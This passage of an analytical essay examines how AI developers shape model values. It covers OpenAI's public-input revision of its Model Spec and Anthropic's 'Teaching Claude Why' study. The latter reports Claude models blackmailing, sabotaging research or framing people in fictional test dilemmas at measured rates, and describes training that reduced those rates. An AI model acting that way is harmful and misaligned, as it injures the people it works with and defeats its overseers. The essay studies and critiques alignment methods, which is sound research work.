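A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

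The 80% may overstate support for the Model Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from human preferences, so it might have agreed with many participants even without the document. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much difference the document made.

OpenAI then used both researchers and a reasoning model to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers sometimes noticed things the model missed. For one conversation, they inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The company then reviewed the proposals internally.

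OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes one change OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new wording allows such content when it addresses a broad or unspecified audience, and makes clear that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

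OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that many participants favoured. It rejected allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It already supported allowing erotica for consenting adults in principle, but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

These are sensible reasons for caution, but participants had judged single answers and never considered the wider risks. OpenAI could have explained those risks and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, so it can't be sure that it interpreted their rankings correctly. The project concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, including cultural ones, for later research. It reported changes to the rules but did not report testing whether the chatbot's behaviour had moved closer to what participants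 wanted.

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI collected evidence about public opinion but did not give the public authority. Participants could influence the rules, but the company decided which of their preferences to accept. OpenAI hoped to make its rules more legitimate and acknowledges that a largely automated process may not be enough to achieve this. A representative panel with a binding vote on a few specified questions would give the public more power than a much larger survey whose results the company could set aside.

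### Training on a description of character

Developers can also train a model on text about the character they want it to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the company's constitution for its Claude models. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how different kinds of extra training affected Claude Sonnet 4.

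| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also include ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | About 1% |

The advice was the least similar to the test, yet it worked best and needed only about a tenth as much text as the ordinary examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

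Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it good behaviour. If this also holds for cultural values, explaining to a model how to weigh family duty against personal freedom could influence its advice on situations that no labeller had seen. This is a guess, because the study tested serious misconduct, not family advice or manners. Most people, whatever their culture, would agree that a chatbot shouldn't commit blackmail, but they would agree less easily on when an adult should disobey a parent.

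Some of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, because the researchers wanted the model to learn good psychological habits. These aims are reasonable, but families, and probably cultures, differ on what counts as a healthy boundary between parents and grown children. A developer could therefore teach a model a cultural norm while thinking of it simply as mental health.

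Whose values a written constitution reflects therefore depends on who writes it, and partly on the model that interprets it. For the advice data, Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit the constitution more closely. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. Two models might revise the same answer differently, and earlier human labels may have influenced how each of them reads the text. Labels also still have a more direct role, because Kutasov and colleagues present their methods as an addition to reinforcement learning, not a replacement for it.

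Outsiders can read a published constitution and object to particular passages, which they can't easily do with a hundred thousand unexplained choices. The panel that González Barman and colleagues propose for labelling guidelines could also write or revise a constitution. To find out how much it matters who writes the constitution, a developer could ask panels in Seoul and Oslo to write separate guidance on family, religion and manners, then train a copy of the same model on each version. People in both cities could compare the two models' advice without knowing which panel had written the guidance.
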